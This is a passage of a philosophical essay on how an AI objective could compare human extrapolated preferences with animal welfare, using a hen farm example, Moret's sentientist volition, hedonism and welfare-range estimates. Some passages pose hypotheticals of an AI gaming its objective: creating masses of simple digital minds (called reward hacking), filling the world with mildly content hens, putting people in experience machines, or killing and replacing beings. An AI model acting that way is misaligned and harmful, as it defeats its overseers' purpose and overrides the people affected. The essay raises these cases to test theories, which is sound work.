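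Morreau and Weymark reach the same conclusion. In their framework, one can choose any ranking that meets the other conditions for one set of scales, and invariance then fixes the ranking for every other set. For the hybrid, this means that one can choose any *k* for one pair of units, and that choice determines *k* for all other pairs.

Hedden and Nebel accept this freedom because they want a framework that suits many different concepts, and they expect the reasons for combining dimensions in a particular way to be specific to each concept. But the freedom is most of the problem for an AI that has to decide about hens. Still, their reply means that a defender of *k* could justify it as a moral judgment about how much suffering and preferences should each count. She doesn't have to discover that a certain amount of suffering equals a certain strength of preference, as one might discover that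 two objects weigh the same.

Some defenders of the old invariance condition don't confuse units with real changes. Hedden and Nebel mention an argument from knowledge, which says that if two situations are indistinguishable, nobody could know that a ranking that treats them differently is correct. This has some force against the hybrid. The signs that welfare scientists look at can show that one state is worse for a hen than another, and perhaps by how much, but it's much harder to see how they could show that all of her feelings are 100 times fainter than a person's. Some philosophers of physics hold, more radically, that a quantity such as mass consists only of relations between things, so that doubling every mass would change nothing. Applied to hens, this would mean that there is no fact about how intense their feelings are beyond how those feelings compare with one another. Hedden and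 Nebel reasonably think that such claims are far more contentious than the truism about units, but the argument from knowledge is a serious worry for anyone who has to choose a number.

The human side also raises a problem, because if a person's utility only summarizes her choices among lotteries, doubling the strength of all her preferences changes none of those choices, and it isn't clear that there is any quantity to double. The reply is easier to defend if preferences have a real strength that underlies the choices. Yudkowsky's 2004 account already assumes something like this by giving a strong volition more weight than a weak one. A defender of the hybrid who adopts the reply therefore has to explain what the strength of an extrapolated preference is, and then find evidence or a moral argument that connects it to how a hen feels.

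## Using one currency for humans and animals

An AI could avoid comparing people's preferences with hens' feelings by using the same measure for both species. It could extrapolate the hens' wishes as well as the people's, or it could count the people's feelings as well as the hens'. Philosophers have defended both options, and either would replace the hybrid objective.

### Extrapolating every sentient being

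Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* proposes that a superintelligent AI should serve what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in more ideal circumstances. A sentient being is one that can have good or bad experiences. Moret calls this goal Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He keeps Yudkowsky's method and changes only whose wishes it includes, so that pigs, wild birds and any future sentient digital minds would count alongside humans.

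Moret's main argument is that an AI that extrapolates only human wishes would leave animals dependent on human goodwill. He compares it to two designs that hardly anyone would accept, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds it and another that extrapolates only men's wishes. After enough reflection, the chief executive or men might care about everyone else as much as about themselves. Moret thinks we should still reject both designs, because there is a real chance that they wouldn't, and everyone else would then depend on their goodwill.

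Moret thinks animals would fare worse than the excluded humans. People tend to care less about beings who are distant from and unlike them, and factory farming shows how little weight people can give to animals' suffering compared with the pleasure of eating them. Animals and digital minds are also easier to harm on a vast scale. Wild animal populations can go on suffering without anyone's effort, and digital minds may be easy to copy, whereas people in misery would try to escape or stop having children. Moret most fears that a civilisation guided by human wishes would spread wildlife to other planets, or run detailed simulations of nature, and so create far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

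According to Moret, Yudkowsky thinks programmers who gave animals a vote would be unfair to the many people who don't want animals to have one. Moret replies that leaving animals out is just as unfair, since the AI will affect them too. Yudkowsky can't exclude them for being powerless, because he includes children and people who have never heard of AI.

These are good arguments against an AI that serves only human wishes, but they support the hybrid objective just as well. The hybrid also gives hens a term of their own, so what happens to them doesn't depend entirely on human goodwill. The example of the men-only AI shows that excluded beings' interests should enter the objective directly, but not that those interests should take the form of extrapolated wishes.

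Moret's worry about locking in today's values is a better argument against the hybrid. The hybrid's designers would decide in advance that nothing matters for a hen except how she feels. Moret thinks many animals may have goals much richer than having good experiences and avoiding bad ones. If a hen cares about her chicks, and not just about the feeling of having them near, the hybrid would permanently leave this out, whereas an AI that extrapolated her wishes could discover it.

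### What an animal would want on reflection

Moret has to answer the objection that animals may have no reflective wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's full definition requires that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", but a dog has no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate its wishes. A nematode worm could not use more knowledge or better arguments, so its idealized goals would be the same as its present ones.

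Moret replies that every sentient being has desires, since it at least wants to have good experiences and be free of bad ones. He adds that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either. The AI would do that by building a detailed model of each mind and improving the model, so a squirrel's inability to reflect doesn't matter. He thinks that if this is possible for human minds, it is probably possible for simpler ones.

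The first part of the reply seems right, but the second is weaker. A person already thinks about what she wants and has some idea of who she wishes she were, so her reasoning and ideals give the improvement a direction that a squirrel's mind doesn't provide. One designer might give the model squirrel language and another might give it a better memory and a sense of its own future. The two models could end up wanting different things, and nothing about the actual squirrel would make either of them correct. This is a severe case of what Yudkowsky calls spread, and in his scheme it should reduce the weight of the squirrel's wishes.

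The preferences of an extrapolated squirrel may also not represent the actual squirrel. Moret discusses a related objection from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that extrapolation would in effect replace present people with an enhanced version of humanity. Moret replies that the AI would change only its models of these beings and leave the actual beings unchanged.

If the AI later enhanced the animals themselves, Moret thinks they could survive this. On one theory of identity, an animal is a living organism and survives as long as its metabolism continues. On another, it is a psychological being and survives if the change is gradual, it keeps its old memories and many of its old desires, and new abilities don't crowd out old ones. For humans, the second theory also requires that the person freely choose each step. Animals can't do this, so he follows other philosophers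 in requiring instead that the process not undermine an animal's control over its life.

This may show that the squirrel would survive, but not that its extrapolated wishes should decide how we treat it. A person could in principle hear how her extrapolated self reached its conclusions and accept or reject them. Yudkowsky gives a wish less weight when that reasoning would be hard to explain to her, and nobody could explain it to a squirrel. Moret could point out that nobody can explain it to a newborn baby either, and that babies surely count. But unlike a squirrel, a baby will probably grow into someone who can judge the extrapolation.

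If extrapolation adds little to a hen's preferences, her volition is a wish to feel good and not to feel bad, and Moret's AI would use nearly the same facts about her as the hybrid does. If it adds a lot, it's unclear why the result would still be her volition. Moret admits that we currently have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like. He thinks we should include squirrels anyway, because leaving them out increases the risk of enormous suffering. The hybrid can reduce that risk without anyone having to guess what those preferences are.

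### Predators, ants and beings that don't exist yet

If the AI extrapolates the preferences of every sentient being, it includes those of predators, such as a fox's desire to catch hens. Moret can't rule out that predators' preferences would lead the AI to bad goals, but he thinks the risk is tiny because their victims' preferences would count too. He thinks the desire to be free of unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, and so many victims would have it that their preferences would almost certainly outweigh the predators'. If the AI extrapolated only human preferences, the victims' suffering would matter only as far as humans sympathized with them.

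This is a good answer to the worry about violence, but it does not rule out Yudkowsky's wider worry that extrapolated animals might want strange things that humans would hate. It also assumes that the AI can compare how strongly different species want things and add up the results. If every animal had an equal vote instead, human wishes would hardly matter, because there are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or more than two million for every human. The AI could give an ant's wish less weight because it is weaker, or because ants may not be sentient, but then it would need a scale of strength that covers both ants and people.

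Moret cites a division of the designers' task into standing (whose interests count), measurement (how to identify them) and aggregation (how to combine them). His proposal mainly addresses standing. He includes any being with more than a negligible chance of being sentient, since he thinks even some chance of harming someone matters. Brian Tomasik, in *CEV*, calls the set of minds that Yudkowsky extrapolates totally arbitrary, and asks why it leaves out animals, dead people and humans who might have been born. Moret's line is less arbitrary than most, but he offers much less on measurement and aggregation, which the exchange rate between humans and animals depends on.

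Moret's proposed AI serves only the beings that exist at the time of each decision. If it tried to satisfy all the beings that would exist after it acted, it could create a vast number of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy them all, and ignore everyone else. Moret calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. New beings count as soon as they exist, but the beings that already exist decide whether to create them. He expects extrapolated beings to foresee the danger and refuse to create minds that would outvote them.

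The hybrid objective can be exploited in the same way. With 100 sanctuary hens at +2 each, the hens' term is 200*k*, and with 1,000 such hens it would be 2,000*k*. An AI maximizing W could therefore fill the world with mildly contented hens. Its designers could borrow Moret's rule and count only the hens alive at each decision, but then the suffering of hens bred into misery would not count against the breeding plan until they hatched. Moret accepts a similar gap and relies on the AI to stop the suffering almost at once.

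He claims that there are very strong reasons to include animals, which other reasons might outweigh, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should build this AI. An AI that cared about all sentient beings would do more harm than one that cared about fewer if it mistakenly pursued the exact opposite of its goal. An AI that valued digital minds might create many of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. Trying to include animals could also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

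### Counting only how everyone feels

Using feelings as the currency avoids having to work out what a squirrel would want if it were wiser. The approach goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves. In 1789 he wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. If he is right, a hen's pain belongs in the same sum as a person's, and there is no reason to use extrapolated preferences for humans instead of feelings.

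In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in arguing that only states of consciousness are good in themselves, and that they are good to the extent that they are desirable for the being that has them. Singer had been the best-known defender of the view that satisfying preferences is what matters, so his change of mind attracted attention.

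The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived Bentham's idea. He distinguished decision utility, which we infer from people's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience is while it lasts. Researchers can record experienced utility moment by moment, above or below a neutral point, and add it up over time. In one experiment, Kahneman and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the volunteers did this for 60 seconds and then kept the hand in for 30 more while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it involved more pain in total. People seem to judge a past experience largely by its worst moment and its end.

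This is strong evidence against using people's raw choices to measure how they feel, but weaker evidence against using their extrapolated preferences. A volunteer who knew exactly how both trials felt might well choose the shorter one, and one purpose of extrapolation is to correct such mistakes.

In philosophy, hedonism is the view that only pleasure and suffering matter for a person's welfare. *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism* (Fletcher 2009) quotes a version from Fred Feldman, in which each episode of pleasure is worth exactly the amount of pleasure in it and a life is worth its net total. An AI whose objective used this measure would not have to convert preferences into units of feeling, because it would count equal amounts of pleasure equally, whoever has them.

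For the farm, this means replacing the people's utilities with their hedonic welfare. Suppose each person's hedonic welfare is 5 if they keep the cages, 4.5 after the reform, and 2 if the farm becomes a sanctuary. The gaps are smaller than before because people partly get used to having less money. If one unit on the hens' scale equals one unit on the people's, the totals are 50 − 600 = −550 for Keep, 45 − 100 = −55 for Reform and 20 + 200 = 220 for Sanctuary, so Sanctuary is best by a wide margin.

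### What people lose under hedonism

A hedonic total counts truth, achievement and staying alive only when they affect how someone feels. Philosophers usually test this view with the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfectly convincing simulation of any life. Hedonists must accept that life in the machine is as good for the user as a real life that feels the same.

This matters more for an AI than in a seminar because a powerful AI could turn the farm into a sanctuary and put the ten people in machines that make it seem to them that they still run the old business. They would feel as they do now, so the total would be 50 + 200 = 250, higher than for any of the original three options. This option would still come first if a unit on the hens' scale were a thousandth the size of a unit on the people's. The people would presumably refuse if asked, because they want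 to run a farm, not just feel as if they do.

Some hedonists reply that the reluctance to enter the machine is mostly a preference for whatever life one already has. In one study, when researchers asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay. Truth and achievement also usually make life more pleasant, so it's useful for people to value them for their own sake.

Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, avoids the first reply by comparing two lives that feel identical from the inside and asking whether they are equally good for the people living them, rather than whether anyone would enter the machine. If the life with real friendships is better than the simulated one, welfare can differ even when experience doesn't, and hedonism is false. Lin thinks this gives us some reason to reject hedonism but doesn't decisively refute it, which seems fair.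 The appeal to usefulness doesn't help much with a powerful AI, since the AI could supply pleasure without the truth or achievement that normally comes with it.

Death raises a similar problem. For a hedonist, a painless death is bad for a person only because she misses the pleasure she would have had. If an AI painlessly killed her and replaced her with somebody equally happy, total pleasure would not change, however much she wanted to finish her life's work. The hybrid objective counts her wish to live, but it gives hens no similar protection. It would count no loss if the AI painlessly killed a hen and replaced her with an equally contented one.

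### Whether one theory of welfare must fit every being

The hybrid treats people's deaths and hens' deaths differently because it uses two standards. Invariabilism is the view that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that has welfare, and variabilism is the view that it isn't. Fletcher uses these terms for a different dispute, about whether something that benefits a person in one context must benefit her in every context.

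Lin defends the first kind of invariabilism in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018). According to Frugé, in *Structuring Wellbeing*, Lin argues that a single theory is simpler, and that nobody has a good explanation of why different theories should hold for different beings.

It is hard to explain why something would be good for one species and not for another. The philosopher Richard Kraut suggests that unimpeded flight is good for birds but not for fish. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, considers why this might be so. If flight is good for birds because it helps them find food and mates and escape predators, then it is only a means to other things. Fish also benefit from moving freely, and for both animals this seems to matter because it helps them satisfy desires, find pleasure and avoid pain. Birds and fish would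 then share one kind of good and reach it in different ways.

Lin's other argument, in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, targets theories on which a thing is good for someone only if she relates to it in a mentally demanding way, such as by judging it valuable. A newborn can't do this, but his life can go well, so some simpler theory, perhaps hedonism, must be true of him. Suppose he feels a lot of pleasure and little pain, and this stays the same as he grows. One day he becomes able to value things but hasn't yet begun to value anything. If the demanding theory is true of everyone with this ability, his welfare falls from very high to zero at best, although his life feels no different. Lin finds it implausible that merely gaining an ability could do this, and concludes that the demanding theories aren't true of adults either.

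The hybrid seems to face the same problem when it switches from feelings to wishes. A defender can answer that the AI uses extrapolated wishes rather than present ones, and that the boy would surely want his own comfort if he knew more, so his score needn't fall sharply. But the AI would then be extrapolating the wishes of a being who doesn't yet reflect on anything, and Moret can ask why it shouldn't do the same for a hen. The best answer is probably that the boy is developing into a reflective person. This is a real difference, but it concerns his future rather than what is good for him now.

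One variabilist reply is Bruckner's *Human and Animal Well-Being*, which offers one desire theory for humans and another for animals. On his account, a human benefits from satisfying desires she can give reasons for, while an animal's desires don't have to meet that standard. This is close to the hybrid's division between reflective and unreflective beings, although his theory of animal welfare is based on desires rather than feelings.

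Frugé takes a middle position. He thinks that, for any being, something is good because the being values it, in a very basic sense that needs no concepts. Different things are good for different beings because they value different things. A dog values comfort and a full stomach, while a person may value knowledge or the survival of a forest. His view can also explain why gaining abilities changes someone's welfare, since anyone who begins to want knowledge or love can be harmed and benefited in new ways. On this view, the welfare of Lin's boy never falls to zero, because he goes on valuing warmth and food.

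Frugé's position is the most promising for a defender of the hybrid, because a single explanation would produce one standard for people and another for hens. But it fits the hybrid exactly only if hens value nothing except their own feelings. If a hen values her nest for its own sake, hedonic welfare only approximates her good, though perhaps fairly closely.

A defender could instead deny that the hybrid is a theory of welfare. She might hold that people have a right to shape the future according to their considered wishes, while animals have a claim only to good treatment. Frugé mentions a similar split in morality, which the philosopher Robert Nozick called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Kantianism here roughly means respecting people as beings who govern their own lives. Lin's arguments don't apply to this version, because one theory of welfare could still be true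 of both people and animals. But the exchange rate becomes harder to understand, because the AI would be weighing a person's say over her life against a hen's welfare, rather than one being's welfare against another's.

Lin's own view suggests another possibility, that one list of goods could apply to all beings even if some of them can't attain everything on it. Lin (2014) argues in *Pluralism About Well-Being* that every pleasure is to some extent good for the person who feels it, and that there must be at least one other basic good. Lin (2021) leans towards a list in *Philosopher Spotlight* that probably includes something like satisfied desires or achieved goals. On such a list, pleasure would be good for both hens and people, and achievement would be good for any being capable of it.

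This would preserve most of what the hybrid is for while correcting how it treats human pleasure. The hybrid counts a person's pleasure only as far as she would want it, so it gives no weight to an ascetic's comfort if he still doesn't care about it after full reflection. Yet it gives weight to the same comfort in a hen. If pleasure is good for everyone, the AI should count it for the ascetic too.

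### Comparing strengths and intensities

Suppose the AI adopts Moret's proposal, and each extrapolated hen wants only to feel better. Her preferences then follow her welfare, and we can score her options 0 for the cages, 5 for the reform and 8 for the sanctuary. The AI still needs to know how much weight to give one unit of a hen's preference relative to one unit of a person's.

*Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals*, a forum post, describes the same problem without the idealization. It would measure people's welfare by the preferences they endorse after thought, and animals' welfare by the preferences they reveal in their choices. If reflective preferences always took priority, this would be practically the same as ignoring animals. If the two can trade off, someone has to choose a multiplier between the human and animal scales, which the post acknowledges may be "fairly arbitrary".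 On the farm, the multiplier has the same thresholds as *k*, because the gaps between the hens' scores haven't changed.

| What the AI counts | Each person (Keep, Reform, Sanctuary) | Each hen (Keep, Reform, Sanctuary) | Reform wins if one hen unit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid objective | 10, 8, 0 | −6, −1, 2 | 0.04 to 0.27 of a person's preference unit |
| Everyone's volition | 10, 8, 0 | 0, 5, 8 | 0.04 to 0.27 of a person's preference unit |
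| Everyone's feelings | 5, 4.5, 2 | −6, −1, 2 | 0.01 to 0.08 of a person's hedonic unit |

Switching to everyone's volition also loses the hens' neutral point, which the AI needs to decide how many hens there should be.

Hedonism also needs a multiplier. Under hedonism, the AI treats equal pains equally, but an assessor who rates a caged hen at −6 has only placed her on a scale for hens. If one unit on that scale is a twentieth of a unit on the human scale, the totals are 20 for Keep, 40 for Reform and 30 for Sanctuary, so Reform, the compromise, has the highest total. If it's a two-hundredth, Keep does. The AI needs an estimate of how intense a hen's feelings can be compared with a person's, and the Anima International estimate of that ratio ranged from one to about 100,000.

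If feelings have real intensities, there is a fact about whether a caged hen suffers more than a person with a toothache, even if we can't find it out. An AI that used feeling as its one currency would be uncertain about that quantity, but it would no longer have to decide how much of one thing to give up for another. Using desire as the currency, as Moret does, helps less because a desire in itself has no obvious intensity. He says that a being's desire to escape unbearable suffering is the strongest it can have, which is plausible because the suffering is so intense. His comparisons between species may therefore depend on comparing feelings.

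How much the choice of currency matters in practice depends on how much of human welfare consists of feelings. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare even if they aren't all of it. It roughly concludes that replacing hedonism with another theory would probably change the estimated gap between humans and other animals by a factor of less than ten. That is small compared with a range of 100,000, but the top of the band in which Reform wins on the farm is less than seven times the bottom, so a tenfold change could move the AI straight from Keep to Sanctuary.

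Lin's kind of list would make the comparison more manageable. The AI could compare a hen's pain with a person's pain, which are at least the same sort of thing, and then compare the person's pain with everything else she cares about. People make the second kind of comparison within their own minds all the time.

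## Taking the exchange rate from how people trade their own pain against other goals

A person who turns down a painkiller because it would make her drowsy at her daughter's wedding is weighing how she feels against something else she wants. The hybrid objective has to connect preferences and feelings, and humans have both, so *k* could come from two comparisons, one between a person's feelings and her preferences and one between her feelings and a hen's.

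### Building k from two smaller rates

Let *e* be the number of units of preference utility a person would give up to gain one unit of her own hedonic welfare. Suppose one of the ten people has chronic pain that lowers her hedonic welfare by 4 units, and a treatment would end it. She would accept the reform, which lowers her preference utility by 2 units, to get the treatment, but she would accept nothing worse. Then *e* is 2/4, or 0.5.

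Let *r* be the size of one unit of a hen's hedonic welfare relative to one unit of a human's. Suppose both welfare scales run from −10, the worst state the species can experience, to 10, the best. If a hen's worst and best experiences are 30% as intense as a human's, *r* is 0.3, and a caged hen at −6 feels about as bad as a person at −1.8.

The exchange rate is the product of the two:

k = e × r

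This works because *e* is in preference units per human hedonic unit and *r* is in human hedonic units per hen unit. The human hedonic units cancel, which leaves preference units per hen unit. With *e* at 0.5, the farm comes out like this:

| r | k | Keep cages | Reform | Sanctuary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 85 | 77.5 | 5 | Keep cages |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 10 | 65 | 30 | Reform |
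| 1 | 0.5 | −200 | 30 | 100 | Sanctuary |

Reform is best whenever *r* is between 0.08 and about 0.53.

The calculation gives the same answer in any units, because a larger hen unit raises *r* in proportion. Doubling the size of the human hedonic unit doubles *e* and halves *r*.

The impossibility theorem applies only when nothing links the people's numbers to the hens' numbers, and here two comparisons link them. But the formula makes a moral assumption. It gives a hen's feeling the same weight as an equally intense human feeling, and it takes that weight from how people trade their own feelings against other goals.

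### What people would give to be free of pain

Pain feels bad, but it also stops people from walking, working and seeing friends, so someone who would pay a lot to be rid of it may be paying mostly for what she could do afterwards. To find *e*, researchers need to know how much she would pay to avoid the feeling alone.

*Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals* suggests using data from EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Researchers could compare the life satisfaction of people who have different amounts of pain but are alike in the other four areas. The difference in satisfaction would be roughly the weight they give to the pain itself. The post warns that the data may not be precise enough about how intense, frequent and long-lasting the pain is, and it gives no figure for *e*.

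An extrapolated *e* might be higher or lower than the one in the data. People often avoid activities that hurt even when they think, on reflection, that those activities matter more than avoiding the pain. Correcting this would lower *e*, but correcting the mistake Kahneman's cold-water volunteers made about the more painful trial would raise it.

The post also gives a reason to think that preferences and feelings are similar enough to compare. When a person reflects on whether a job is worth the pain, she has to start from how the job and the pain strike her, because otherwise she would have nothing to weigh. She feels these judgments before she reasons about them. If that's right, her considered preferences are partly made of the same kind of felt judgments that a hen has. This makes *e* easier to understand but doesn't show how large it is.

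### Estimating how intensely a hen can feel

Most attempts to find *r* estimate a species' welfare range, the distance between the worst and best hedonic states it can have, compared with the human range. The best-known figures are in Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which covers 11 farmed species from pigs to silkworms.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's feelings directly, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They assumed that pleasure and pain evolved because they were useful. Feelings might tell an animal what is good or bad for it in a way that makes it act, give it a common currency for making decisions, or help it learn. The researchers listed over 100 traits that could indicate how richly a species' feelings serve these functions, and searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. They combined the results in several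 models and ran simulations to get a range of possible values.

They also adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, which they judged partly by how fast a light can flicker before an animal sees it as steady. And they adjusted for the probability that the species is sentient at all, so the published figures already average over the chance that chickens feel nothing.

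The median estimate for chickens is 0.332, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.002 and 0.869. The median is 0.515 for pigs and 0.031 for shrimp, though the top of the shrimp range is 1.149, higher than the human value. With *e* at 0.5, the chicken estimates give a *k* of 0.001 at the 5th percentile, 0.166 at the median and 0.43 at the 95th. These values favour Keep, Reform and Sanctuary respectively, so this evidence alone doesn't rule out any of the three options.

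Rethink Priorities is more confident about the rough sizes of welfare ranges than about exact figures. Its researchers put a probability of 0.65 on humans and the vertebrates they studied having welfare ranges within a factor of ten of one another, assuming hedonism is true and the animals are sentient. An *r* of at least 0.1 would be enough to rule out the cages when *e* is 0.5, but 0.1 is only slightly above the 0.08 at which Reform overtakes Keep.

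The same page uses the ranges to value a move from cages to cage-free housing. Its example assumes that a chicken's range is 10% of a human's, that caged hens are half as badly off as they could be, and that cage-free hens are a quarter as badly off. If human welfare runs from −50 to 50, a chicken's runs from −5 to 5, and the move takes a hen from −2.5 to −1.25. The gain of 1.25 is 2.5% of the 50 units between the neutral point and a human in full health, so the researchers value it at 0.025 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, a measure of lost healthy life) per hen per year. The result depends on where a hen's neutral point lies. If her welfare ran from −9 to 1 instead, the move would gain 2.25 units and be worth 0.045 DALYs.

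*Desire theories of welfare and nonhuman animals* counts DALYs among the measures based on what people want on reflection. Treating one DALY as equal to 50 units of feeling therefore assumes a rate between preferences and feelings instead of finding one, which hides the step that *e* is supposed to make explicit.

To combine *e* with these ranges, researchers also have to use the same human scale for both. The top of Rethink Priorities' human range is the average welfare of an average person in full health. If researchers measured *e* on a scale whose top was the greatest pleasure a human can feel, the human units would no longer cancel.

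### How far to trust the ranges

The estimates assume hedonism, so they are poorly suited to comparing the whole welfare of humans and chickens. The researchers say that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds, but not much more. The hybrid objective shouldn't make this cut, because it needs *r* only to compare feelings, and people's preference utilities already include everything else they care about. Cutting 0.332 to 0.11 would count people's other goals against the hens a second time.

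A more serious worry is that the method may not detect the intensity of feelings at all. Brobin's *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from counting the traits each species has. A shrimp and a bonobo both count as social, although a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. Many species are recorded as lacking a trait only because nobody has looked for it. It's also unclear whether some of the traits make an animal's strongest feelings any stronger. Anxiety, for example, might crowd out other feelings instead of adding to them.

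Bob Fischer, one of the project's researchers, agreed with these criticisms in his reply. He called the models toy models and said he had never taken the precise numbers all that seriously. He added that the models err in both directions, because more research on neglected species would probably raise their estimates, while measuring traits by degree would probably lower them. He thinks the alternatives deserve low confidence too.

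According to Fischer, the models make sense only alongside the view that researchers shouldn't assume differences between species that they can't justify. Someone who starts out thinking that chickens feel much less than humans would need far more evidence to arrive at 0.332. I think a person should accept 0.332 if she is suspicious of unexplained differences in feeling, but the evidence alone isn't enough to establish it.

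### Counting neurons instead

In *Quantifying Animal Well-Being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons*, Budolfson and Spears adapt the method economists use to compare well-being between humans. Economists can't observe well-being, so they estimate it from consumption, using a formula in which each extra dollar adds less well-being. Budolfson and Spears estimate a species' capacity for well-being by taking a measurable feature, such as the number of neurons in the brain, and raising it to a power, ψ. They regard neuron counts as a crude proxy for very large analyses and allow for better measures where data exist, such as counts of particular kinds of neuron.

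They don't choose a value for ψ. In their illustration, birds have 150 million neurons on average and humans have 86 billion, so a bird's capacity is about 0.0017 of a human's if ψ is 1 and about 0.000003 if ψ is 2. They recommend testing whether a policy still looks best across such values of ψ.

On the farm, Keep wins by a wide margin under both figures when *e* is 0.5. But the example has only ten hens per person, and real egg farms have far more. Reform would overtake Keep at about 4,600 hens with ψ at 1, and at about 2.6 million with ψ at 2.

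Brobin, following work by Adam Shriver, criticizes neuron counts because many neurons may serve purposes unrelated to feeling, such as calculation, and because neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. St. Jules, in *Animals matter a lot on non-hedonic views*, suggests that a brain with more neurons might be able to attend to more things at once. But he expects diminishing returns, and gives substantial weight to the possibility that the number doesn't matter once an animal has the right kind of attention.

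Diminishing returns would mean a ψ below 1. In the discussion of Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo reports that an exponent of 0.188 fits the ranges in a related book by Fischer fairly well. Applied to the bird figure above, it gives an *r* of about 0.30, close to the chicken median of 0.332. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches therefore depends on the choice of exponent. With *e* at 0.5, Reform wins when ψ is between about 0.1 and 0.4.

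Budolfson and Spears call ψ a normative parameter, meaning that it partly expresses a value judgment. This is hard to reconcile with the two-step rate. If *r* is a fact about how intensely hens feel, people's values shouldn't affect it. If *r* isn't such a fact, choosing ψ is much like choosing *k* directly.

### Putting animals in a social welfare function

A social welfare function combines everyone's well-being into one figure for comparing policies. The farm's W is a simple example. Economists have begun to build larger ones that include animals, and Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, reviewed 73 publications on this and related methods. They report that practical policy evaluation doesn't yet use social welfare functions. These functions are appealing because they can use units of well-being instead of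 money, and hens have no income with which to bid against humans for better housing.

Budolfson and Spears's function multiplies four things for each species, then adds the results across species: its population, its capacity for well-being, how well its members fare relative to that capacity, and how long they live. In their example, climate change causes a species of bird to lose a million years of life. If the birds would have fared as well relative to their capacity as people do relative to theirs, the loss equals about 1,700 human life-years when ψ is 1, and about 3 when ψ is 2. With a capacity of 0.332, the chicken median, the loss would equal 332,000 human life-years, so the result varies by a factor of about 100,000 depending on the capacity assigned to the birds.

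In *Monetizing the externalities of animal agriculture*, Kuruc and McFadden (2023) added a welfare function that includes animals to a model of the climate and the economy with a farming sector. They used it to estimate the costs that meat production imposes on animals and, through greenhouse gases, on people, which buyers don't pay for. Under their baseline assumptions, the total was large. In an earlier draft, Kuruc and McFadden (2021) explain that the result comes mainly from animal welfare, which depends on the assumption that farmed animals' lives are worse than not existing. They call this assumption untestable, though they find support for it.

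That assumption matters because a small error about the neutral point can turn an argument for fewer hens into an argument for more. In the farm example, a fourth option would be to close the farm, so that no hens live there and people and hens both contribute 0. The reformed farm scores 80 − 100*k*, so it beats the closed one only while *k* is below 0.8, because each hen at −1 lowers the total. If the reform raised hens to +1 instead, the reformed farm would beat the closed one at any *k*, and adding hens would raise its score.

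Dusel and Wieck found that nearly all of the most developed studies, which carry the calculation through with data, rely on hedonism. They report Fleurbaey and Leppanen's objection that this is partly human-centred. Mental states matter a great deal to humans but may matter less to other species, so counting only mental states gives humans a hidden priority. If Fleurbaey and Leppanen are right, no value of *r* can make up for what hedonic welfare leaves out.

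### People who accept great pain for their goals

Many parents would go through almost anything for their children, and people ruin their health for a cause or a career. If people accept that much suffering for their goals, *e* may be small, and hens would count for little even if they felt a great deal. St. Jules suspects that many people are thinking of this when they say that humans matter much more. Humans seem more willing to suffer for their goals than other animals are for anything, which suggests that human desires are stronger relative to suffering.

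He thinks the inference fails. A person who readily accepts pain may care more than others about her goals, or she may care less than others about pain, perhaps because of her beliefs or self-control, and we can't tell which from her choices.

The difference can decide what happens to the farm. Suppose nine of the ten people have an *e* of 0.5, and the tenth, whose grandparents founded the business, has an *e* of 0.01. If she minds pain less than the others do, it makes sense to average everyone's *e*, which gives about 0.45. With *r* at 0.3, *k* is about 0.14, and Reform wins. If she instead cares far more about the farm, it makes sense to treat everyone's suffering as the common measure and divide each person's utilities by that person's *e*. Under the reform, each of the nine then loses 4 hedonic units and the tenth loses 200, for a total of 236. The hens gain 500 of their own units, which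 equal 150 human ones, so Keep wins, but only because of the tenth person's loss.

St. Jules compares people like her to utility monsters, imaginary beings with so much at stake that everyone else has to give way to them. The most fanatical people would dominate any sum that used suffering as its measure, whether their aims were religious, moral or selfish. He thinks this could be morally repugnant. Excluding the fanatics by hand wouldn't solve the problem, because it also exists to a lesser degree between any two people who differ in how much pain they will accept for their goals.

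He adds that animals probably can't talk themselves out of their suffering as humans sometimes can, so they may mind it more. If an equal pain mattered twice as much to a hen as to a person, *k* would rise from 0.15 to 0.3, and Sanctuary would win. A being that had preferences but couldn't suffer would have no *e*. St. Jules accepts that his objections also weaken the argument that animals must matter a lot because humans care so much about avoiding their own pain.

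These replies are persuasive against using suffering to compare one person's preferences with another's. They are weaker if something else already makes people's preferences comparable, as the farm example assumes. Then *e* can differ between people without any one person dominating the result, and an average is a reasonable summary. But the two-step rate can't provide that comparison.

### A price that rises with the pain

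St. Jules also objects that people feel differently about different kinds of suffering, so choosing any one kind to measure against seems arbitrary. A person might give up almost nothing to avoid a mild headache and almost everything to avoid torture, in which case there is no single value of *e*.

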